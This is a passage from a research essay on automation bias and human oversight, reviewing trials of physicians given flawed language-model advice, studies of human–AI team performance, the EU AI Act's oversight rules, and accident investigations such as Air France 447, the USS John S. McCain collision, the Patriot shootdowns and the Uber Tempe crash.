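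Doctors followed wrong automated advice long before language models. *Black Box Warning* describes a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, patients received unnecessary drugs as a result.

### Physicians with a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of flawed language-model advice, run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. NEJM Clinician reports that all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The training covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers, according to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar, 2025).

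The physicians diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, which about 70% did. For one group, the researchers planted serious errors in the advice on three of the six patients. This group scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free advice, according to the newsletter AI-Rx. The newsletter also gives a reduction of 14 percentage points, presumably after statistical adjustment, since the plain difference is 11.6. If the planted errors had no effect on the other three patients, the plain difference on the affected ones was about 23 points. Because both groups had AI advice, some of this gap comes from correct advice that the first group didn't get, and the trial can't show how far these physicians fell below their unaided level.

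A later trial did measure unaided performance. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries 16 questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw the answer from CORA, a system that uses a language model to search medical sources and cite them, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

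The physicians lost more right answers by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice, although the title emphasises false reliance. They failed to adopt CORA's answer in 61 of the 171 decisions where only CORA was right, and gave up their own in 17 of the 48 where only they were right. The published counts imply that CORA's advice was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), about five percentage points better than the physicians who used it. Physicians who always knew whether to believe CORA or themselves would have scored 94%.

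CORA may have had an unfair advantage because its language model could have seen the questions, which came from public test sets, in training. Using a model from the same family, CORA scored only 62% on open-ended questions about newly published cases. That score isn't directly comparable with its score on the public test sets, since open-ended questions are harder to guess, but a physician's own judgement may add more on cases that are unfamiliar to the model.

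Doctors may also treat AI differently in a real clinic. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which researchers checked whether physicians had copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes. A computer could barely distinguish notes written with the chatbot's help from those written without it, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. They took this as strong evidence against direct copying. But physicians who ignored the chatbot would have produced the same result, and the comparison can't show what physicians do when the advice is wrong.

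### When a second opinion makes things worse

The physicians who used CORA did better than physicians alone but worse than the AI alone, as did people who used Patton and colleagues' naval aid. The same pattern holds on average across many kinds of task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), which means the average person with AI would beat about 74% of people without it. But they did worse than the better partner alone, whether that was the person or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations.

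The result depended heavily on which partner was better. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, and when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from the same series of experiments:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
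| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who are good at a task may also be good at knowing when to overrule the AI. Improving on the AI's answers becomes harder as the AI gets more accurate, because there are fewer errors to fix and more right answers to spoil. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *f* the share of its errors that the person fixes, and *b* the share of its right answers that the person spoils. Together they are right in *a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*f* of cases. The person improves on the AI only by fixing more answers than they spoil, which requires (1 − *a*)*f* to be greater than *ab*.

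Suppose a person checking the AI's answers fixes half of its errors. If the AI is 73% accurate, she can spoil up to 18% of its right answers before she does more harm than good. The limit is under 6% at 90% accuracy and 0.5% at 99%. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' trial avoided about a third of CORA's errors but spoiled about a tenth of its right answers, twice the limit for people who avoid that share of errors. This calculation treats every error as equally bad, but a person who spoils many trivial answers may still be worth having if she catches the few errors that would kill someone.

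Vaccaro and colleagues' comparison is slightly biased against the combination of person and AI. If the two are equally good alone and researchers measure each imperfectly, the higher of their scores will usually be a little too high by luck. This probably doesn't explain the whole loss, because the combination still did better than people alone when people were the better partner, even though the same bias applied.

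In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026) updated the analysis with experiments on generative AI, almost none of which were in the first review. AI agents searched for and read papers, and extracted 1,955 results from 420 of them. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but did 0.35 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few researchers had tested the AI by itself, and it shrinks to 0.20 without the outlying experiments. The margins of error of the old and new estimates overlap, so the loss may not have grown. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, and the agents may have misread others. The analysis also covers only peer-reviewed papers, which tend to test older models.

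*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial of 50 physicians in which those with a language model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. In a 2026 trial described in *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians with AI did clearly better than physicians with conventional resources, but not reliably better than the AI alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes more generally that when AI is already better than people at a decision, human involvement has often made the result worse unless someone designed the collaboration carefully.

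That conclusion applies best to written cases, where somebody has already examined the patient, chosen the relevant facts and typed them up. Even when the AI makes the final diagnosis without a doctor's help, it relies on that description, to which a doctor may have contributed a great deal.

People and AI can also do better by working separately and then pooling their answers. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses by people and AI models on over 2,100 written cases. Pooling human and AI diagnoses gave better results than either kind alone, because people and models made different errors. This advantage may disappear if everyone sees the AI's answer before deciding. In *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2025), people identified targets from a simulated drone in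 poor visibility while an AI system coloured each object red or blue. When the colour was wrong, individuals were right 43.5% of the time. Simulated majority votes among eight of them did no better, at 42.6%, because the colour had misled most of them in the same way.

### Developers who thought they were faster

People could correct some of these problems themselves if they could tell when AI was helping them, but METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that experienced software developers could not tell. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. For each of 246 real tasks, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI.

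Before they started, the developers predicted that AI would shorten their tasks by 24%, as The Decoder reports. Tasks instead took 19% longer with AI, but the developers still believed afterwards that it had shortened them by 20%. The true slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 39%, but even at 2%, their later estimate would have been about 22 percentage points too optimistic.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that the ten developers who returned took 18% less time with AI and the 47 new ones 4% less, but both estimates are consistent with a slowdown of up to 9%. METR considers both figures unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks for the same reason. Those were probably the tasks where AI helped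 most, so METR thinks the real speed-up is larger. The slowdown in the first trial is therefore out of date as an estimate of AI's effect on developers.

The finding about self-judgement has held up better, although nobody has repeated the comparison with current tools. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers. Their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast, but their median estimates of the increase in their work's value were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the first trial, or they may have overcorrected.

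Developers soon find out whether their code works, but they never see how long the same task would have taken without AI, so they get no signal that they should rely on it less. Working with AI may also take less effort, which could make the task feel shorter, though the trial did not test this.

### Explanations and displayed confidence

There is only poor evidence that explanations help people reject wrong advice by exposing bad reasoning. In the nurse study, annotations made little difference when people also saw a prediction, even when the highlighted data contradicted it. In Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), Rayo said the prediction, a solid red bar, "swept everything else away". *AI Consilium* also describes a randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual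 explanations did not remove the harm.

Physicians made better decisions when they thought a citation supported CORA's correct advice, but worse ones when they thought a citation supported its wrong advice. When CORA was right and the physician wrong, physicians adopted its answer 77% of the time if they thought a citation supported it, and 34% of the time if they didn't. When CORA was wrong and the physician right, physicians kept their own answer 35% of the time if they thought a citation supported CORA, and 92% of the time if they didn't. The last two figures come from only 23 and 25 decisions. Physicians also decided for themselves whether a citation supported CORA, so those who were already persuaded may have been more willing to see support.

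This pattern could explain why the two meta-analyses disagree about explanations. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues compared human–AI teams with the better of the human or the AI working alone, and found that explanations had no significant effect. In 2026, they compared people working with AI to people working unaided, and found a larger improvement when the AI gave explanations. If explanations mainly make people accept more advice, they will raise average accuracy when the AI is usually right, without helping people catch its errors. However, the 2026 analysis was exploratory, and the experiments with explanations may have differed from the rest in other ways.

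Displayed confidence had no significant effect on average in the 2024 meta-analysis either. It can help only if it is lower when the advice is wrong, and Steyvers and colleagues found that a language model's wording often doesn't become less confident when it is wrong. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used ratings from other models instead. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in the advice for three. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and an accuracy score averaged from three language models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9.

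That is one of the better results for any remedy, but the trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. Planted errors may also be unusually easy for other models to detect. Models sometimes make the same mistakes, and then the light could turn green for a wrong answer and make the physician trust that answer more.

### Deciding first, warnings and deliberate errors

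People who commit to their own answer before they see the advice have something to compare it with. Chanda and colleagues had every physician answer first, but in the 48 cases where the physician was initially right and CORA was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer 17 times. The study had no group that saw the advice first, so it cannot show whether physicians would otherwise have done this more often. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial in which physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they used it for a first or a second opinion.

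A short delay may give people time to form their own impression. In another drone experiment with 17 people, Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026, *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*) compared an AI system that marked objects instantly with one that was slower. When the AI was wrong, people were right 50.2% of the time with the instant system and 61.1% with the slower one. The slower system was also more accurate overall, which if anything should have made people trust it more and follow its errors more often, so the delay may have helped. The researchers had told participants that the AI was imperfect and that they should make their own decisions, but those using the instant system still did no better than chance when it was wrong.

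Experiencing errors may work better than hearing about them. In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, people learned to use a diagnostic aid in a simulated control task. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, although they still didn't check everything. Doctors using language models might benefit from the same training, but the physician trials described above used planted errors for testing rather than training.

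Most of these remedies take time. In the 2024 trial, physicians with a language model spent 519 seconds per case and those without one spent 565, a difference that was not significant. In a later trial of patient-care tasks, which *AI Consilium* also describes, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer. Someone who must decide before seeing any advice has to do the whole job first, so AI can make her more accurate but can't save her that time. For an operator who is already busy, as in the earlier queue example, even slightly slower decisions can cause very long delays.

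It would take less work for people to decide first on only a random sample of cases. This would also leave a record, which the developers lacked, of how often the person and the AI were each right. Alternatively, an organisation can give the person and the AI different parts of the task, so that nobody has to redo the AI's work. Only three of the experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' first review fixed such a division in advance, too few to show a reliable benefit. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work was associated with better results relative to both people alone and the better partner alone, but this was again only a correlation.

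### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in medicine, recruitment and policing. Companies that provide these systems must design them so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output, override it and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, which the Act calls automation bias.

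When the EU adopted the Act in 2024, it set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems and August 2027 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

The trials show that awareness is not enough. The physicians in Pakistan had just spent 20 hours learning about language models and how to evaluate their answers, and flawed advice still lowered their scores. But neither they nor the drone operators were compared with an untrained or unwarned group, so awareness may have helped somewhat. Skitka and colleagues' earlier training on automation bias did reduce one kind of error, following wrong recommendations. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* also cites recent work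 in which physicians seemed to gain more from AI when they had been trained to use it, but the trials being compared differed in other ways too.

All the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' study had AI training, but those who also had a signal about which particular answers to doubt did better. This suggests that awareness alone is not enough, because a general warning can only make an overseer more suspicious of all the advice, including the advice that is right. Morey, Rayo and Woods criticise Article 14 for calling for human oversight without examining how AI changes the overseer's decisions. They want companies to test people and AI together before release, on cases where the AI does well, moderately and badly.

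## What accident investigations show

A company can test people and AI together only on the failures it thinks of, whereas accident investigators have to explain failures that nobody prevented. Official reports on four accidents, involving an airliner, a warship, an air-defence system and a self-driving test car, are detailed enough to compare with the three classes of failure.

### Air France 447, 2009

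Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on the night of 1 June 2009. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigators, the captain left the cockpit at about 2:02 and two co-pilots took over. Eight minutes later, the airspeed readings became wrong, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to "alternate law", in which the computers no longer prevent the pilots from stalling the aircraft.

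The co-pilots' control inputs destabilised the flight path and the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. None of the three pilots diagnosed the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board (AeroSafety World, 2012).

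The co-pilots faced an extreme workload transition, from supervising a cruise to flying by hand at high altitude without reliable speeds while working out what was wrong. But nobody measured their workload, so the overload is an inference from the timing. The BEA did not include overload among the six events it listed as leading to the crash. Four of the six involve a failure to recognise something. The crew did not connect the loss of speed readings with the procedure for it, were late to notice that the flight path had changed, did not identify the approach to the stall, and did not diagnose the stall itself.

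The captain missed the first ninety seconds, but he did not diagnose the stall either in the nearly three minutes that remained after he returned. Overload may therefore explain the co-pilots' first reactions better than it explains why nobody understood the situation later. This evidence is limited, because the captain had to make sense of the situation without having seen how it began.

There is little sign that the pilots trusted the autopilot too much, since it was no longer flying the aircraft. The subjects of the BEA's 41 recommendations included pilot training, arrangements for relieving the captain, flight simulators, cockpit ergonomics and regulators' oversight of airlines.

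### The USS John S. McCain, 2017

On 21 August 2017, the US Navy destroyer John S. McCain turned into the path of the tanker Alnic MC in the crowded Singapore Strait. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured. The destroyer's crew thought the steering had failed, but it was working the whole time.

Sailors could steer the destroyer from several stations, including the helm and the lee helm on the bridge and a station called aft steering. That morning the steering was in backup manual mode, the ship's usual setting according to Soule. In this mode, any station could take over the steering without the helm's agreement. Other modes required two people to complete a transfer, a safeguard that The Maritime Executive describes. The Transport Safety Investigation Bureau's *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), Singapore's official report, and the Naval Safety Command's *USS John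 S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* give the following sequence:

| Time | What happened | What the crew believed |
|---|---|---|
| 5:19 | The captain sees the helmsman struggling to steer and control speed at once, and orders the lee helm to take the throttles | The helmsman will keep the steering |
| 5:20:40 | The lee helm has control of the steering as well | The helm still has the steering |
| 5:21 | The helmsman reports a loss of steering | The steering has failed |
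| 5:22 | The captain orders a lower speed, but only the left propeller slows | Both propellers are slowing |
| 5:23 | Aft steering takes control twice within 17 seconds, with the rudder turned 33 degrees left at one point | Probably unsure which station is steering |
| 5:23:58 | The tanker hits the destroyer | |

The helmsman had been holding the rudder slightly to the right against the current, so the ship began to drift left when he lost control of the steering. The transfer had also unlinked the two throttles. When the lee helmsman moved one of them to slow the ship, the difference in thrust between the propellers turned it further left.

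The misunderstanding is better documented than the one on Air France 447, because investigators could compare the helmsman's report with recorded data on which station controlled the steering. Nobody on the bridge checked whether the steering had really failed. Pressing an emergency button would have restored control and probably prevented the collision, according to findings by the US accident investigator, the NTSB, reproduced in PassageMaker.

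The sequence began when one helmsman had too much work. Dividing his duties was a reasonable remedy, but it required a transfer of control that the crew did not know how to carry out properly. Their mistake created a false emergency, which occupied the bridge team so completely that they lost track of the ships around them.

The lee helmsman was on temporary duty from a cruiser with a very different console. The written procedures did not explain how to transfer control between stations, and the NTSB found that the sailors on watch were acutely fatigued. Misplaced trust in automation played no obvious part in the accident.

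### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Patriot is an air-defence system that detects and classifies objects in the sky and, as MIT Technology Review explains, displays the results to the crew as icons on a screen. It had classified one aircraft as a ballistic missile and the other as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars.

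The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, described Patriot's operation in the war as largely automatic and said that operators had learned in training to trust the software. Such trust is reasonable in a heavy missile attack, when a crew that stops to question each classification may act too late. But in thirty days Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights.

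Even a very accurate classifier will make mistakes in those conditions. With 60 Patriot units and 41,000 flights, there were up to about 2.5 million pairings of a unit and a friendly flight. If the system mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile once in every million pairings, it would produce two or three false missiles. That is about one for every four real ones, so a crew who saw a missile on the screen would have much more reason to doubt it than if only one missile in a million were false. Many units were never near a given flight, so there were fewer opportunities for error than this, and the error rate per opportunity was probably higher.

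The crews also had few ways to check. The electronic system for telling friend from foe "performed very poorly", in the Board's words, and a battery's links to other radars and commanders were so weak that it could be "very much alone". Under the earlier rule for when a check is worthwhile, the crews had little reason to make one, because it was unlikely to catch a mistake and a delay could be fatal if the missile was real. The crews relied on the classifications more than the conditions warranted, so the evidence supports misplaced trust, but it does not show complacency.

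According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), training had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills officers needed to keep track of aircraft had declined. This decline may have connected the misunderstanding to the trust, because an officer who has lost track of friendly aircraft has less reason to question a wrong icon.

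The Board recommended giving operators more control over the system. The trials of AI advice suggest this won't help much unless operators also have independent information, because people often accept wrong advice even when the decision is theirs. The Board also recommended repairing the identification system and improving the links between radars, which would supply some of that information.

### The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018

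On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo with an operator in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. It had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was travelling at 45 miles an hour.

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. It kept reclassifying her and was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, as Fortune (2019) reports. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, according to Smart Cities Dive. At that point, the system was designed to rely on the operator to act and not to use emergency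 braking to lessen an unavoidable crash.

The operator was looking down towards where she had put her phone. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 113 metres away and travelling at 45 miles an hour. Hard braking would have stopped it in roughly 29 metres, so a driver who saw her then would have had about four seconds to react. In the dark, a person might have seen her later than the sensors did, but the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 24 metres away, too close to stop in time.

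The NTSB called the operator's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". The term fits because she looked away for long periods from a system that was still in development and could kill someone. It is less clear that she trusted the car too much, since a bored person may look at a phone without any opinion about the software.

The NTSB ruled out fatigue and a lack of knowledge about the driving system as factors, so there is no evidence that the operator misunderstood what the car could do in general. She did not know what it was doing at that moment, but only because she was not looking. She may have had too little to do, since the car was on its second lap of an established test route, but nobody measured her workload.

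Uber had made the system more dependent on the operator's attention by disabling the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking while Uber's software was in control, and by reducing the number of operators in each car from two to one. After the crash, it made Volvo's systems available again. It also told the NTSB that its new software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before impact.

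### Which failures the evidence supports

The evidence for each class varies a great deal between the four accidents:

| | Workload | Misunderstanding | Misplaced trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air France 447 | Likely, from the timing | Strong | Little evidence |
| John S. McCain | Strong for the helmsman before the transfer | Strong | Little evidence |
| Patriot | Plausible, from the time pressure | Strong: crews fired at aircraft classified as missiles | Moderate: training encouraged it |
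| Tempe | Weak: perhaps too little to do | Little evidence | Strong for too little checking, weaker for trust |

Misunderstanding may look so common partly because it is easier to document than workload or misplaced trust. An investigator can compare what a sailor reported with what the steering system recorded, but the recording doesn't show how busy he was or how much he trusted the console. When a workload failure leads to a misunderstanding, the evidence may show only the misunderstanding.

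### Design, training or organisation

Investigators also have to decide which causes to put first. In August 2019, the NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* named the Navy's lack of effective oversight as the probable cause of the McCain collision and the bridge team's loss of situation awareness as a contributing factor. In November, for the Tempe crash, the NTSB instead named the operator's failure to monitor either the road or the driving system as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors.

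In both accidents, someone at the controls made an error that an organisation had made more likely. The different order may be justified, since the sailors were trying to do their jobs while the Uber operator was looking at her phone. But anyone who compiled statistics from probable causes would count one accident as an organisational failure and the other as human error.

Different investigators also emphasised different causes of the McCain collision. The U.S. Navy criticised the captain for ignoring advice to post a larger, more specialised team early, and found that nobody on the bridge was properly trained for a steering emergency. The NTSB found that the design of the touch-screen controls had made the crew's errors more likely, and gCaptain's account focused on this design. The NTSB's statement of probable cause includes the use of backup manual mode but not the touch screens.

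Better training would have helped this crew, but a system that required two people to agree to every transfer would also have protected poorly trained crews. The NTSB recommended both kinds of change. It wanted helmsmen to prove they could transfer control, and ships with this system to stay out of backup manual mode except in an emergency.

### Classifying failures by what went wrong with the automation

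Workload, misunderstanding and misplaced trust describe the operator's side of a failure. Skraaning and Jamieson, who ran the experiment with licensed nuclear crews, start from the automation instead. They wrote *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2023) because researchers disagreed about what counts as an automation failure. Some meant only a fault in the automation itself, while others included any misconception an operator had about it. Skraaning and Jamieson proposed three categories:

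- **Elementary automation failures:** an automated function stops working or gives wrong results because of a fault in its hardware or programming.
- **Systemic automation failures:** parts of the system interact badly. For example, the automation may work as designed but receive wrong data, or operate in conditions it was not designed for.
- **Human–automation interaction breakdowns:** the way the automation works with people is at fault. For example, it may have hidden modes, or fail in a way that operators can't recognise.

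One classification of failures puts human and organisational slips and misconceptions in a separate group, including those that result from poor training, fatigue or excessive workload. Its purpose was to help researchers create more realistic failures in experiments. Fifteen commentaries followed in 2024.

In *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, Cooke objected to the separate group for human slips. Drivers may misunderstand a car because the manufacturer calls its system "Autopilot", or because their training has not kept up with software updates. Cooke would therefore study how the whole system of people and machines responds to a failure. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that "automation failure" would be too broad a term to be useful if it covered every bad outcome. They added that it is hard to reproduce a whole organisation in a simulator.

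The McCain collision supports Cooke's objection. The console's design and the sailors' poor training both contributed to one mistaken transfer, so the scheme splits a single error between two groups. But Skraaning and Jamieson are right that an experimenter needs a more specific failure to simulate than "the whole system failed".

Shayne Loft, another commentator, asked how an elementary failure that gives operators wrong information differs from an interaction breakdown that misleads them. Skraaning and Jamieson answered that they classify failures by mechanism, even if two mechanisms affect the operator in the same way. In an elementary failure the automation loses a function, while in a breakdown the interaction is poorly designed. An engineer can tell the two apart, but an operator who sees only a wrong number may not be able to.

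Endsley complained that the scheme doesn't relate causes to effects. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that a classification is not a causal model, and that simple chains of cause and effect are a poor fit for complex systems. Erin Chiou worried that people could use the terms to blame operators, so Skraaning and Jamieson reworded parts of the scheme. They also accepted that they should have included designers' failures of foresight. None of the commentators defended the narrow range of failures that most experiments use.

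### Skills, rules and knowledge

In *Framing Automation and Human Error*, Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) offered an alternative based on Jens Rasmussen's division of human behaviour into skills, rules and knowledge. A driver uses a skill to stay in lane, a rule to stop at a red light, and knowledge to work out a new route when a bridge is closed. They argued that automation has equivalents of skills and rules. An autopilot's continuous control resembles a skill, and software that acts when certain conditions hold follows a rule.

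The main example is MCAS, the software involved in two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down for 8.5 seconds at a time if the autopilot was off, the flaps were retracted and a sensor indicated that the wings were at too steep an angle to the air. In both crashes the sensor was wrong, but the software followed its rule. A person with the same data could have used their knowledge to infer that the sensor was probably broken, because it had indicated a stall since the start of a flight on which the aircraft was climbing normally.

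Van Paassen and colleagues divided automation failures into four classes:

- **Basic:** a sensor, motor, power supply or other component fails.
- **Design-induced:** the automation follows its rules, but its designers did not foresee the situation or had a different goal from the user's.
- **Coordination:** people cannot properly observe, understand or control what the automation is doing.
- **Systemic:** several automated functions interfere with each other or compete for the operator's attention.

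Skraaning and Jamieson found these classes intuitive but said they only partly fit the theory. Basic failures correspond to skills and design-induced failures to rules, but coordination and systemic failures don't correspond clearly to any level. Van Paassen and colleagues saw no equivalent of knowledge-based behaviour in the automation of early 2024, but AI agents can now reason about whether a reading makes sense. A scheme that covers these agents would also need a class for faulty reasoning.

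Air France 447 shows how the schemes differ in practice:

| Event | Skraaning and Jamieson | Van Paassen and colleagues | Workload, misunderstanding and trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice blocks the speed probes | Elementary or systemic | Basic | A machine fault, outside all three |
| The autopilot disconnects and the control law changes | Systemic | Systemic, if several warnings competed for attention | Workload transition |
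| The pilots do not recognise the stall | Interaction breakdown if the displays hid it, otherwise a human or organisational misconception | Coordination, if the displays hid it | Misunderstanding |

The first row is ambiguous. Skraaning and Jamieson classed an earlier case of iced airspeed instruments, on Midwest Express flight 490, as an elementary failure, but they also list faulty sensors under systemic failures. In the last row, both of their possible answers depend on how well the displays worked. The label "misunderstanding" applies in either case but does not identify what needs fixing.

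A researcher recreating the accident in a simulator could use Skraaning and Jamieson's scheme to help specify the fault, such as iced probes that cause the autopilot to disconnect. The researcher could use the three classes to help decide what to measure in the crew, such as how busy they are and whether they know the aircraft has stalled.

### Hindsight and guesses about states of mind

Investigators judge a crew's actions knowing which clue mattered. The helmsman of the McCain believed that the steering had failed, and to him the emergency button was one of several possible responses in a procedure that the crew had not learned properly. The button looks like the obvious solution to investigators because they know that the steering was working.

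Investigators can reduce hindsight bias by putting someone else in the same position. The Transport Safety Investigation Bureau did this in a simulator for the master of the Alnic MC, in what it called a substitution test. The substitute also slowed the ship instead of turning it, which suggests that the master's choice was natural. But the substitute ordered the engines full astern, a much stronger response than the master's. This was a single test, and the substitute may have expected an emergency. The investigators did not report a similar test for the destroyer's crew, whose mistakes started the sequence of events.

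Investigators also have to infer what people were thinking, and the people involved may be dead, mistaken or afraid of prosecution. After the Tempe crash, the operator told investigators that she had been monitoring the driving system's display and had not used her phones until she called emergency services. The NTSB included her account in its preliminary report but concluded in its final report that her personal phone had distracted her throughout the trip. According to Soule, both sailors who might have transferred the steering on the McCain said they were transferring the throttles. They may well have been sincere, because someone who presses the wrong button by mistake believes it is the right one.

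The NTSB found that the McCain's bridge team "lost situation awareness", but such labels can be criticized for only redescribing a failure. The NTSB's more specific findings are more useful. For example, it found that the team did not notice that the throttles no longer matched because nobody was monitoring how the lee helmsman carried out his orders.

### The times it ended well

An accident report rarely shows how often people made the same mistake without causing an accident. The Naval Safety Command described four incidents in which crews lost control of their steering or thought they had, although the steering equipment was working:

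- A ship leaving port did not respond to its helm because aft steering still had control after tests the day before. Tugs held the ship in place, and the crew found the mistake within 20 minutes.
- Sailors starting a watch thought the ship was on autopilot when it was in hand steering. It drifted about 40 degrees off course towards a tug and its tow, and passed roughly 800 yards from them.
- A sailor in aft steering mistook his ringing phone for the steering alarm and took control while the ship was sailing beside another. The crew corrected this within a minute of discovering it.
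- A crew mistook a compass fault for a loss of steering and made an emergency manoeuvre away from the ship beside them.

The second of these is a clear case of mode confusion, and the others resemble the McCain collision in different ways. The crews in these incidents had enough time or space to recover. The Naval Safety Command chose the incidents as lessons, so they can't show how common such mistakes are either. The McCain's bridge system had run for years without a major incident, according to gCaptain, but crews may have made and corrected many mistaken transfers in that time.

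The same problem affects the other accidents. The BEA examined earlier cases in which A330s and A340s lost reliable speed readings in cruise but did not crash, so icing alone cannot explain the crash of Air France 447. The Defense Science Board's summary on Patriot gives the number of friendly flights, but not how often crews saw a friendly aircraft displayed as a missile and held their fire. Strasbourg was unusual because investigators could estimate how often crews made the suspected error.

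Even a strong pattern across accidents can mislead if investigators don't know how common the same behavior is on ordinary journeys. Suppose investigators study ten crashes of automated cars and find the driver was looking away in eight of them. If drivers look away 20% of the time, crashes are 16 times as frequent per hour when they are looking away as when they are watching. If drivers look away 80% of the time, crashes are equally frequent either way, so looking away appears to make no difference. The crash reports would be identical in both cases, so researchers also need to observe drivers on ordinary journeys.

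## What is seen when automated systems and AI agents are in everyday use

Researchers can observe ordinary journeys by putting cameras in people's cars. AI companies keep logs of what users approve and when they step in, hospitals record what doctors find with and without AI, and two public databases collect reports of AI failures. This evidence covers real work that has consequences, often over months, which is too long for a laboratory experiment. But people usually choose when to use the automation, and there is rarely a control group, so a change in their behaviour may be caused by something other than the automation.

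### Drivers and partial automation

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recorded 29 volunteers driving for a month with Volvo's Pilot Assist, a partial automation system. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* reports that in two of the three groups, people using the system were more likely to take their hands off the wheel or do something like check a phone in the last two weeks than in the first two. The third group did these things often from the start, and was distracted for more than 30% of the time with the system on, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*. The software had changed between groups, but the researchers could not tell whether this explained the differences.

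The example of the ten crashes lacked a figure for how much of the time drivers look away. If that share is 30%, and the driver was looking away in eight of the ten crashes, crashes are about nine times as frequent per hour of looking away as per hour of watching the road. This ratio could understate the danger, because drivers may pick up their phones mainly when the road is empty and a crash is unlikely anyway.

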